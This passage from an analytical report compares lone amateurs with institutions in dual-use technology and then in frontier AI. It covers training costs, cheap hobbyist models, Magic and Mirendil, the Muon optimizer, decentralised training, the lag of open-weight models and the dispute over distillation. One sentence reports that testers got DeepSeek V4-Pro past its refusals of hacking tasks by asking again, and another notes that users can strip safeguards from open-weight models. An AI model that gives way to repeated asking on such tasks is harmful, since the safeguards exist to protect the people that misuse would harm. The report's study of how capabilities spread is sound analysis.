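| The 414s, 1983 | Small team | Narrow win | – | Skill |
| Robert Morris's worm, 1988 | Student with university computers | Narrow win | – | Skill |
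| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Small team | Narrow win | – | Skill |
| Mirai, 2016 | Small team | Narrow win | – | Skill |
| David Wu, KataGo, 2019 | Employee with company computers | Narrow win | – | Capital |
| Bruce Simpson's cruise missile, 2003 | One person | None | – | Law |
| Josiah Zayner's gene injection, 2017 | One person | None | – | Capital |
| N-Prize teams seeking orbit | Small teams | None | Over 69 years so far | Capital |
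| Open Insulin | Volunteer network | None | Over 40 years so far | Skill and capital |
| RaDVaC vaccine, 2020 | Small team | None shown | – | Capital |

The strict definition of "lone" admits only one unpaid person with their own money and tools. The loose definition admits everybody in the table.

| Outcome | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Outpaced | 1 | 6 |
| First in public | 0 | 3 |
| Matched at the same time | 0 | 0 |
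| Matched after a lag | 4 | 9 |
| Narrow win | 3 | 8 |
| None of these | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 31 |

Using the stricter definition cuts the number of cases by two thirds and the number of clear victories from six to one. The remaining victory is Bellard's pi record, but calculating pi is not a dual-use technology, so the table contains no lone amateur under this definition who clearly outpaced institutions in one.

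Even the strict count uses a loose definition of "lone amateur". Bellard may have had an employer, Merkle and Torvalds were students, Daugirdas had two helpers at the launch pad, and the September 2026 hacker relied on AI models that others had built.

The table lists only known cases, so it cannot give a success rate. Of the 31 cases, 26 ended in some kind of success, which would be an implausibly high rate for amateurs. People are more likely to remember and record successes, and even the failures in the table are unusually well known. Nobody knows how many other people designed weak ciphers, lost interest in writing an operating system or built rocket motors that burst. The table may also miss successes, especially by hackers who were never caught.

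The table is more useful for comparing the conditions under which outsiders did well. On the loose definition, four cases of outpacing in dual-use technology remain: the Wrights, Goddard, the Berlin club, and Diffie and Hellman on digital signatures. All four fall between 1903 and 1976. In each case the field was young enough that nobody had solved the problem yet, and the outsider either could afford the experiments or didn't need any. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, but later outsiders in the table mostly found single flaws or arrived at something that institutions already had.

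Outsiders' lag behind institutions seems to have depended more on the field than on the size of the team. In rocketry, Daugirdas, working almost alone, was about 80 years behind the V-2, and GoFast's team of about 30 was 60 years behind it. In cryptography and software, where copying and experiments are cheap, the measured lags range from about a year to about 20 years, even for individuals.

Among the rockets and satellites, only OSCAR 1 had a short lag, about four years, because the US Air Force launched it.

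## Building a frontier model outside the major laboratories

As with other software, anyone can copy published AI code and methods for free and try an idea on a small model in an afternoon. But a full-sized attempt at a frontier model, like an orbital rocket, costs far more than one person can pay, and some faults appear only at full size.

### What goes into a model and what it costs

A language model is a large neural network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network a huge amount of text, and the network learns to predict what comes next. The resulting base model can continue a passage but is not yet a dependable assistant. In post-training, the developer refines it by training it on chosen examples and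 rewarding good answers.

Building a frontier model requires compute, data, people and methods. Compute is the amount of calculation, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common estimate of pretraining compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

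Pretraining a leading model now takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Renting 100,000 chips for 90 days at $2 an hour each would cost a similar amount, $432 million.

The final training run is only part of the expense. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments. A laboratory whose final run costs $432 million may therefore need more than twice that sum for research and training together.

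Staff are expensive too, though less so than chips. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. Three hundred people at $350,000 each would cost $105 million a year, and well-known researchers can earn far more.

Data is the hardest input to price. Much of it is free to download, but developers pay people to clean it, label it and write examples. Developers may also face legal costs. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

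Training methods are free to copy once published, but discovering them takes researchers and experiments. Better methods have higher algorithmic efficiency, meaning they produce more capability from the same amount of compute.

### Compute against methods

A clever outsider with a modest budget might train the best model if methods determine who leads, but has little hope of doing so if compute does. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effects of the two using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, with its training compute, release date and developer.

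Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Typical scores rose with each tenfold increase in compute, for example from 50% to 69%. Over the period they studied, compute for the top model grew about 5,000-fold, or 3.7 tenfold increases. Improvements in methods shared across the field were equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute, or about 0.9 of a tenfold increase.

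Methods mattered much more for models trained with less compute. The compute needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold in about two years among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, although part of that advantage may have come from training on the outputs of stronger models.

The 80% to 90% figure is less certain than the general pattern. It comes from breaking down the scores of two models, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size, so its compute is an estimate. The model was also inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. The formula for compute leaves out post-training, which has since become a much larger part of the work. Some methods also help only at large scale, so the gains from them come from compute and methods together.

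Epoch AI asked instead whether a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute could compensate for the shortfall. Several Chinese companies are in roughly this position. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two of them, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

A better method has the same effect as extra compute, so a poorer developer could try to catch up by inventing one, but this closes the gap only if richer rivals don't have it too. Having little compute encourages developers to use it efficiently, and a failed experiment costs less when the training run is small. But richer laboratories can run more experiments and pay more for talent, and OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important advances, including modern language models and reasoning models.

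Copying is quicker. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But a copier still has to train a new model, perhaps for three months, while the leader keeps improving its own. The leader can also copy its rivals. Epoch AI thinks distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, helps the poorer side most, but would probably only narrow a tenfold gap, not close it.

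Epoch AI admits that its evidence is limited and does not rule out a breakthrough. But its argument concerns companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute. Someone with $10,000 has less than a forty-thousandth of the $432 million in the example above, and would need a far larger advantage in methods than those companies would.

### What a few thousand dollars buys

Hugo Vergnes comes close to the strict definition of a lone amateur. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes how he wrote his training program in the evenings, debugged it on a gaming graphics card and then rented eight data-centre chips for 43 hours. His model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 65 billion tokens. It scored 0.384 on CORE, an average of many short tests on which random guessing scores about 0. OpenAI's GPT-2, a leading model in 2019, scored 0.257.

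His project drew heavily on nanochat, a free program by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. By the formula above, the run took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a two-hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

Others have spent even less. In *nanochat-d24-base-champion*, Bl4ckd09 reports training a 910-million-parameter model on one home graphics card for about 465 hours. *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes volunteers who took turns training the same model, each using one graphics processor.

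Trained researchers can do better with several thousand dollars. *Puro-2B* (Chen, 2026) describes a Tsinghua University model trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens using consumer graphics cards. *Speedrunning GPT3* describes CloverLM, whose makers combined known techniques and claim no new ones.

| Model | Parameters | Cost of main run | Roughly comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vergnes's model | 3.8 billion | $998 | Better than GPT-2 (2019) |
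| CloverLM | 4 billion | $5,600 to $10,000 | OPT-175B, Meta's 2022 copy of GPT-3, on multiple-choice tests |
| Puro-2B | 2 billion | Under $6,900 | A little below Qwen2.5-1.5B (2024) |

Puro-2B has the shortest lag, about two years, but it is measured against Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that was never near the frontier. People with this sort of budget are at least four years behind frontier models. The savings are still large. Chen estimates that training Llama-3.2-3B, a somewhat bigger company model, cost over $1.5 million.

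### Magic and Mirendil

Funded companies outside the major laboratories have come much closer. In September 2026 Magic, a small American company, published *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*. It had matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about one-fiftieth of the compute, for around $0.5 million. It then spent about $4 million on a run ten times larger, and the resulting model beat every open base model Magic tested. Magic estimates that training a model this good with DeepSeek's methods would have cost over $100 million.

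Magic measured how well each model predicted text it had not seen. A model that predicts text well can compress it, so the score is the number of bits the model would need to store each byte. On private computer code, both DeepSeek's model and Magic's cheaper one needed 0.202 bits per byte. Magic's saving varied with the material, from about 21-fold on mathematics papers to about 127-fold on worked solutions to maths problems.

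Magic specialised in code and AI research, and gave less weight to subjects such as local news, sport and famous people. DeepSeek had to spread its compute over a broader range of material. The 50-fold figure therefore partly reflects different aims, and does not show that Magic could build an equally good general assistant for a fiftieth of the price.

Learning to predict text is also only the first stage of training. Magic gave its models a short course of post-training and tested them on 400 hard competition maths problems. The $0.5 million model solved 31%, compared with 65% for the finished DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it had matched at predicting text. The $4 million model solved 72%, close to the 75% of Kimi K3, one of the best open-weight models. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all of them and Anthropic's Claude 5.1 solved 98%. The finished models had presumably received far more post-training,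 so Magic's models could improve with more of it, but that would add to the cost.

The $0.5 million also excludes the cost of the research. Magic's three earlier full-scale models together used about four times as much compute as the $4 million run, and the company trained many smaller models to test ideas. The improvement came from tens of changes over almost two years. By 2024 Magic had raised about $465 million.

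In October 2026 another American company, Mirendil, announced in a post on its website that one researcher with AI agents had trained a base model for code in three and a half months for less than $10 million. The post's title translates roughly as "large-scale pretraining without a pretraining team". 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the post, says the sum included the cost of running the agents, data processing and all the research experiments. It is therefore a more complete figure than Magic's.

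The model, Mirendil-Base, has between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters. The researcher started with an empty code repository and general-purpose libraries, and used only public data and no distillation. The agents wrote more than 99% of the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed faults. The researcher decided what to try and which results to trust.

Mirendil also measured prediction, and only on code. *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026) and 字母榜 report that, across seven unfamiliar collections of code, Kimi K3 had the lowest average error score, 0.193, and Mirendil-Base came second with 0.222. Mirendil-Base finished ahead of several models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model. Kimi K3 had been through post-training, which, as 字母榜 points out, usually makes a model slightly worse at plain prediction, so the real gap between the top two is probably wider than their scores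 suggest.

One person doing the work of a pretraining team is a remarkable change, since large developers commonly assign dozens or hundreds of people to such a project. But the researcher was an employee using an institution's resources, as Samuel Langley was. Mirendil had raised $200 million from investors and had about 20 staff, who came from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One founder, Behnam Neyshabur, had co-led an Anthropic team trying to build an AI scientist, and the other, Harsh Mehta, had led Anthropic's work on automating AI research, according to *mirendil building the system that builds systems*, a page by Kleiner Perkins, one of the investors.

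Mirendil-Base was also the company's first model, so the agents that built it must have run on models from other developers. An outsider could rent similar agents, but would still need the $10 million and enough experience to notice when the agents were wrong. Mirendil is training two larger versions. By late October it had completed 80% of the training for one and 19% for the other, which will have at least 2 trillion parameters.

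Magic and Mirendil compared their base models with open-weight ones because the leading American laboratories do not release theirs. Nobody outside those laboratories knows how efficient the laboratories' methods are. If the laboratories have found similar efficiency gains and also have a hundred times the compute, Magic has caught up on methods but remains far behind on capability.

### Muon, a method from a public contest

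Some of the best training methods do come from people outside the large laboratories. One of them, Muon, began in a public contest to see who could train a small language model fastest on eight data-centre chips. The contest used nanoGPT, another of Karpathy's free programs, and entrants had to reach a fixed accuracy at predicting text. Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* reports that the record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.23 minutes more recently.

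At a rental price of $3 per chip per hour, a 45-minute attempt cost about $18, so contestants, like the Wrights with their kite and wind tunnel, could fail many times. They also had a clear test of success. Keller Jordan, Muon's main author, trusted that test more than academic papers, and he announced Muon without writing a formal paper.

Muon is an optimizer, the part of a training program that calculates how much to change each of the model's parameters. After each batch of text, the program computes a gradient, which gives the direction to move every parameter to reduce the model's errors. The parameters are arranged in large grids called matrices. Adam, the usual optimizer for about a decade, adjusts the step for each parameter separately, while Muon adjusts each matrix as a whole.

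Suppose recent gradients have a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. Simple gradient descent would move the matrix 100 times as far in the first direction as in the second. Muon keeps both directions but sets their strengths to about 1, so the model also learns from weak signals, which may come from rarer patterns in the text. Muon can also take larger steps without making training unstable, so training needs fewer steps.

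Calculating this adjustment exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a series of multiplications that graphics processors do quickly. Robert Gower and other mathematicians at the Flatiron Institute and New York University later worked out the best series and called their version Polar Express. They were professionals who took up a problem that hobbyists had made popular.

In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot used Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Moonshot first had to add weight decay, a small, steady pull towards zero, because some parameters grew too large in long runs. Ordinary weight decay did more harm than good on the contest's tiny model. The contestants could discover Muon for a few dollars, but finding out what a large model needed took a company with far more compute.

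Magic had similar trouble with ideas from the contest, and found that many changes that helped tiny models did nothing for big ones. It now tests each change on three models, the largest using about 100 times as much compute as the smallest. A hobbyist can rarely afford the largest of those tests, and so misses much of the useful evidence.

Muon was a limited win over the large laboratories, because Jordan and his collaborators beat the standard optimizer but did not build a frontier model. OpenAI later hired Jordan. Muon stayed public, and DeepSeek has used it too. A company with 100,000 chips can download it as easily as someone with one chip, so it lowers everyone's training costs without changing who has the most compute.

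### Training over the internet

Volunteers overcame a shortage of compute by pooling their home computers to train the Go program Leela Zero. Each computer could play a whole game of Go without communicating with the others. Training a single language model this way is harder because the computers have to keep combining their updates to the model, and home internet connections are slow.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek V3, which might need 235,000 updates. Over a typical home connection, sending and receiving one full update would take about 8 days, so training would take more than 5,000 years.

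Researchers have greatly reduced the amount of data that computers must exchange to train a model together. In a method called DiLoCo, each computer or group of computers trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before sharing the total change. Developers also shrink each number they send from 32 bits to 8 or 4, or send only the most important changes. In one run, INTELLECT-1, participants trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results. The resulting 10-billion-parameter model performed about as well as a conventionally trained model that had used similar compute.

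The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which wastes some of the work. Using eight groups of computers instead of one has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If that pattern continues, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

Epoch AI thinks these techniques could probably work at frontier scale, but that finding enough computers would be harder. At the end of 2025, the largest completed pretraining runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

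But it is easier to grow 20-fold from a few hundred chips than from a few hundred thousand. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated how proteins move, partly to help find new drugs. At its peak it could have supplied about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, enough for a model like GPT-4 but well short of the frontier. Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same investment in AI chips could support a frontier training run. But Bitcoin's operators expect to earn money, and contributors to a free AI model may not be paid. Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

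When Epoch AI was writing, the company Covenant AI was training a model with 72 billion parameters on Templar, a newer and much bigger network than those used for the completed runs. Templar performed about 9 × 10^17 operations a second. At that speed, it would supply nearly 8 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, about 13 times the compute used in the largest completed run and close to what DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretraining took. The largest AI data centres were still about 300 times as fast as Templar.

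Most decentralised training projects are less amateur than they sound, because companies such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis organise them. Pluralis has, however, trained a model of 7.5 billion parameters with volunteers. Decentralised training could matter more for regulation than for building the best model, because governments can easily find a huge data centre but would struggle to find thousands of small contributors.

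### How long until training is cheap

An outsider who cannot afford a model today can wait for the price to fall. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about threefold a year. Better hardware also gives about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year. Together these would cut costs 4.5-fold a year, which the paper rounds down to fourfold when estimating the future cost of running today's models.

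Suppose a model costs $100 million to train today, and the cost halves every eight months.

1. To reach $10 million, the cost has to fall tenfold. That takes 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months.
2. To reach $1,000, it has to fall 100,000-fold. That takes 16.6 halvings, or about 11 years.

The wait would be shorter if costs fell faster. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate that methods are improving sixfold a year, which, combined with better hardware, would cut costs ninefold a year.

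| Yearly fall in cost | Time until $10 million | Time until $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | 27 months | 11.1 years |
| Fourfold | 20 months | 8.3 years |
| Ninefold | 13 months | 5.2 years |

One long record supports the slower rate. Training a model about as good as GPT-2 cost around $43,000 in 2019, and Simons Foundation puts the cost now at $48. The cost fell about 900-fold in seven years, or 2.6-fold a year, even with cheaper hardware included. But GPT-2 is tiny, and costs for larger models may fall at a different rate. Magic's pretraining became about 500 times as efficient in less than two years. A gain of about sixfold would have matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's efficiency, so most of the improvement went well beyond catching up.

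The frontier also advances while the outsider waits. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If spending on the largest training run grows at that rate, a $100 million run becomes a $460 million run in 20 months. An outsider with $10 million could by then afford today's $100 million model, but that budget would have fallen from a tenth of the leader's to a forty-sixth. Over 8.3 years, the same growth would take the largest run to about $200 billion, though investors may well stop funding larger runs before then.

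Even if they did stop, an outsider with $1,000 would not catch up by waiting. A laboratory that kept spending $100 million would benefit from the same cheaper chips and published methods and could still buy 100,000 times as much compute.

The waiting times matter more than this race for the spread of a dangerous capability. If today's $100 million model had such a capability, a company with $10 million could train an equivalent model in about two years, and a hobbyist with $1,000 could do so in roughly eight to eleven years.

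## Obtaining frontier capability without building it

People can have a capability without being able to produce it. The hobbyists who built the OSCAR 1 satellite got it into orbit only because the US Air Force carried it there. AI models are much easier to share than rocket launches. A hobbyist with $1,000 might have to wait eight years or more to train the equivalent of today's $100 million model, but can already use a model of that quality. The hobbyist has no say, however, over whether a better one follows.

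### Three ways to get a model

The simplest way to obtain frontier capability is to pay for access. The model stays on the provider's computers, and the customer sends it text over the internet. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At such prices an individual can use the same models as a bank, including the best one on public sale.

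The provider keeps control of the model, however. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a provider can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, ban a user or withdraw the model. It can also keep its best model from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

The second way is to download an open-weight model, which its developer cannot then recall. Users can also remove its safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past this by asking again. The developer can still withhold its next model. Epoch AI notes that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, argued publicly for open release in 2024 and that Meta later backed away from it, while Baidu moved towards it after DeepSeek's success.

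The best open-weight models are too big for a home computer. Kimi K2's trillion parameters would take up about 540 gigabytes even after heavy compression. Holding them in memory would require 17 of the largest gaming graphics cards, which cost roughly $40,000 in total. Most people therefore rent time on a hosting company's machines. The company can turn a customer away, but its competitors can offer the same model.

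The third way is to run a smaller open-weight model on a home computer. The weights must fit in the graphics card's memory, along with the model's record of the text it is working on. Epoch AI calculated in August 2025 that Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card then costing under $2,500, could hold about 40 billion parameters. A person with such a card needs no provider or host, so nobody else sees the questions or can cut off the answers. A government could restrict sales of new cards, but it would have to search homes to stop people from using the ones they already own.

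### How far behind the free models are

Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. In October 2025, it estimated that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, with a likely range of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better. Benchmark scores are noisy, so an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of repeated calculations on resampled scores. When Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. That difference is larger than the apparent increase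 since October, so the October and May headline figures are weak evidence of a trend.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and a simpler rule. He counted back from the day a model's weights became public to the day the first closed model with as high a score went on sale. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

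Estimates of the lag behind closed models can vary considerably with the method used. Epoch AI rated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024, while Raschka put it 71 days behind.

Lags on particular skills tend to be longer. Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking and about seven months for following IKEA furniture assembly in photographs.

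| Measurement | What it tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many benchmarks | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Many benchmarks | 3 months (6 for American models) |
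| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models on one gaming card | 6 to 12 months |

The figure for gaming cards is the oldest and may have changed. It also applies to fairly short tasks. A model that reasons at length needs more memory to hold the text it generates, and at 20,000 tokens an RTX 5090 would have room for only about 25 billion parameters.

All these figures describe the best open models. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart of scores on another index, tracks 324 open models, only 23 of which outscored every earlier open model. Someone who downloads one of the others will usually be further behind the frontier.

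### Why the real gap is probably wider

Developers can train on tasks much like those in a public benchmark, but they cannot easily do this for a private one. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on nine public and eight private benchmarks, and finds that open models lag by four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. This suggests that the usual figures understate the gap by nearly half.

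Good scores also don't guarantee a useful product. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks they chose. They still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better software around it.

Cloutier and colleagues also found that open models take about half as long to catch up in each new era of AI as in the one before. An open model needed 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of agents. But these are the times to match a particular model, not the newest one. OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the latest era, so they had newer models well before an open model matched Opus 4.5.

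Lags measured from release dates also leave out the time a laboratory has a model to itself. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI had a fully trained GPT-4 for 218 days before releasing it. They estimate that Anthropic released Fable 114 days after finishing Mythos. If the model that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched had also been finished 114 days before its release, Raschka's 93-day lag would become 207 days, or nearly seven months. Some models never go on sale, and no public index includes them.

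### Distillation and the dispute over it

Distillation helps explain how cheaper models stay so close to the frontier. A developer sends a strong model many questions, saves the answers and trains a weaker model to reproduce them. If the answers include the reasoning steps, the weaker model can learn the method too.

DeepSeek did this with its own reasoning model, R1, using several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as the students. Epoch AI gives the results:

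| Model | Active parameters | Competition maths (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Small student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

R1 uses only 37 billion parameters at a time, but its full 671 billion are far too many to fit on a gaming card. The large student fits on one and kept most of the teacher's ability on these tests. The smallest lost most of it, and its 34% on GPQA is not much better than guessing, since each question has four possible answers.

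Distillation also needs little text. Epoch AI thinks about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, whereas Alibaba had trained a Qwen2.5 model on 18 trillion. But the 4 billion tokens were useful only because Alibaba had already done that training. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of skills.

American companies and officials say Chinese laboratories depend on distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times what the models distilled from R1 needed. The White House's science director later accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Fable 5. According to a personal blog, *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, the director published no proof,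 and Moonshot replied that the 37 days between the two releases were too few to train such a model.

The columnist 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, takes Moonshot's side. Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to original design, including a new optimizer and a new way of handling long texts, which it could hardly have copied from Claude's answers. 佘 also points out that Moonshot produced K3.1 Pro after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation.

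A model can have an original design and still learn from another model's answers. Thirty-seven days is very short for a whole training run but not for some extra post-training, and Moonshot could have used older Claude models, or answers it had collected before the defences improved. But strong reasoning usually requires a model to learn from its own trial and error, as the researcher Nathan Lambert has argued, so distillation is unlikely to explain all of the model's ability. No public evidence shows how much it contributed.

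How much Chinese laboratories rely on American models matters even to hobbyists who will never distil anything. If they rely on them heavily, American companies can make everyone wait longer for open weights by restricting access to those models, but such restrictions will achieve much less if the laboratories rely mostly on their own research.

### The argument that small budgets catch up

The measured lags are for developers with millions of dollars to spend. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that even someone who never spends more than $1,000 will eventually train models nearly as good as the leaders'.

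Their argument depends on diminishing returns. During training, developers track a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues use for the avoidable part is:

avoidable loss = 1,070 × compute^(−0.155)

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the avoidable loss by about 30%, so the absolute improvement becomes tiny as that loss approaches zero.

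Suppose two developers each start with $1,000, which buys 10^20 FLOP. Better chips and methods make each dollar go 3.9 times as far every year, and both developers benefit. One keeps spending $1,000, while the other, the leader, spends about 3.6 times as much each year as the year before. The formula then gives:

| Year | Leader's spending | Avoidable loss, $1,000 model | Avoidable loss, leader | Gap |
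|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

The gap is widest after about three years and then shrinks, even though by year 10 the leader is spending over 300,000 times as much.

But the lag in time keeps growing, even as the two models converge in quality. At year 5 the $1,000 model matches the leader's model from 2.4 years earlier, and at year 10 it matches the leader's model from 4.8 years earlier. Whether the small developer is catching up depends on whether the remaining difference in quality matters.

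Gundlach and colleagues make a similar argument about running a model, which is closer to what most outsiders want. They assume that the price of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year. A tenfold fall in price lets a user run a model ten times as large, which would normally have taken about 100 times as much compute to train. On a fixed budget, users therefore catch up much faster than developers.

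The timing is uncertain. With an older formula, in which loss falls more slowly as compute grows, the gap keeps widening for about ten years instead of three. In the historical data, the best models at a fixed low price have moved closer to the overall leaders, but Gundlach and colleagues call their evidence on training inconclusive.

They raise a deeper objection themselves, which is that the formula describes how well a model imitates a fixed body of human text. Developers now also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, where a model can go beyond its human examples. Small differences in loss can also hide large differences in ability because, for example, only a few words in any large collection of text require arithmetic to predict.

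### What converges and what doesn't

In July 2026 Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson returned to the question with two colleagues in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026). The paper proves that the gap between the leading model and a trailing one always closes eventually on any measure with a maximum, such as a test marked out of 100, because both models approach that maximum and the leader only gets there sooner.

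On a measure with no maximum, the gap usually lasts or grows. It closes only if the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. That function is almost flat, increasing by only about 0.7 as compute goes from 10^20 to 10^40 FLOP. Most of the unbounded measures that Fogelson and colleagues examined rise much faster.

The same two models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose a task consists of many steps and a single mistake ruins it. In this invented example, both models improve, and the leader improves faster:

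| | Small developer | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes per step, now | 1% | 0.5% | |
| Mistakes per step, later | 0.1% | 0.01% | |
| Success on a 10-step task, now | 90.4% | 95.1% | 4.7 points |
| Success on a 10-step task, later | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.9 points |
| Longest task with even odds of success, now | 69 steps | 138 steps | 69 steps |
| Longest task with even odds of success, later | 693 steps | 6,931 steps | 6,238 steps |

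Users who only ever need 10-step tasks will soon see little reason to pay for the leader's model, but the case for paying will grow every year for those who want to hand over a month's work.

A cheap phone can beat the world chess champion, so a better program is no more useful for beating humans. But when two programs play each other, the better one still wins, however good the other has become. Fogelson and colleagues treat such contests separately because success in them depends on being ahead of the opponent, not on reaching a particular standard. Even where models eventually converge, the gap between them can first widen for years.

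### Cheaper computing helps the leaders too

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of cheaper computing. The access effect is that more people can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that everyone, including the richest developer, can do more with the same budget.

Suppose a laboratory has $100 million for training, a university has $1 million, and the cost of training a model of any given quality falls fourfold a year. After about 3.3 years, costs have fallen 100-fold, so the university can train the equivalent of today's $100 million model (the access effect), and the laboratory, with the same budget as before, can train a model that would cost $10 billion today (the performance effect). If the laboratory's model can do something new, whether useful or dangerous, the laboratory will discover it first.

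Open-weight releases greatly strengthen the access effect, because the university can download a model within months and skip the 3.3 years. They have much less effect on who reaches new capabilities first. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, describes the result as "a state of perpetual catch-up", in which closed models keep making new kinds of work possible and open models then make that work cheap.

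### Why an older model can be enough for misuse

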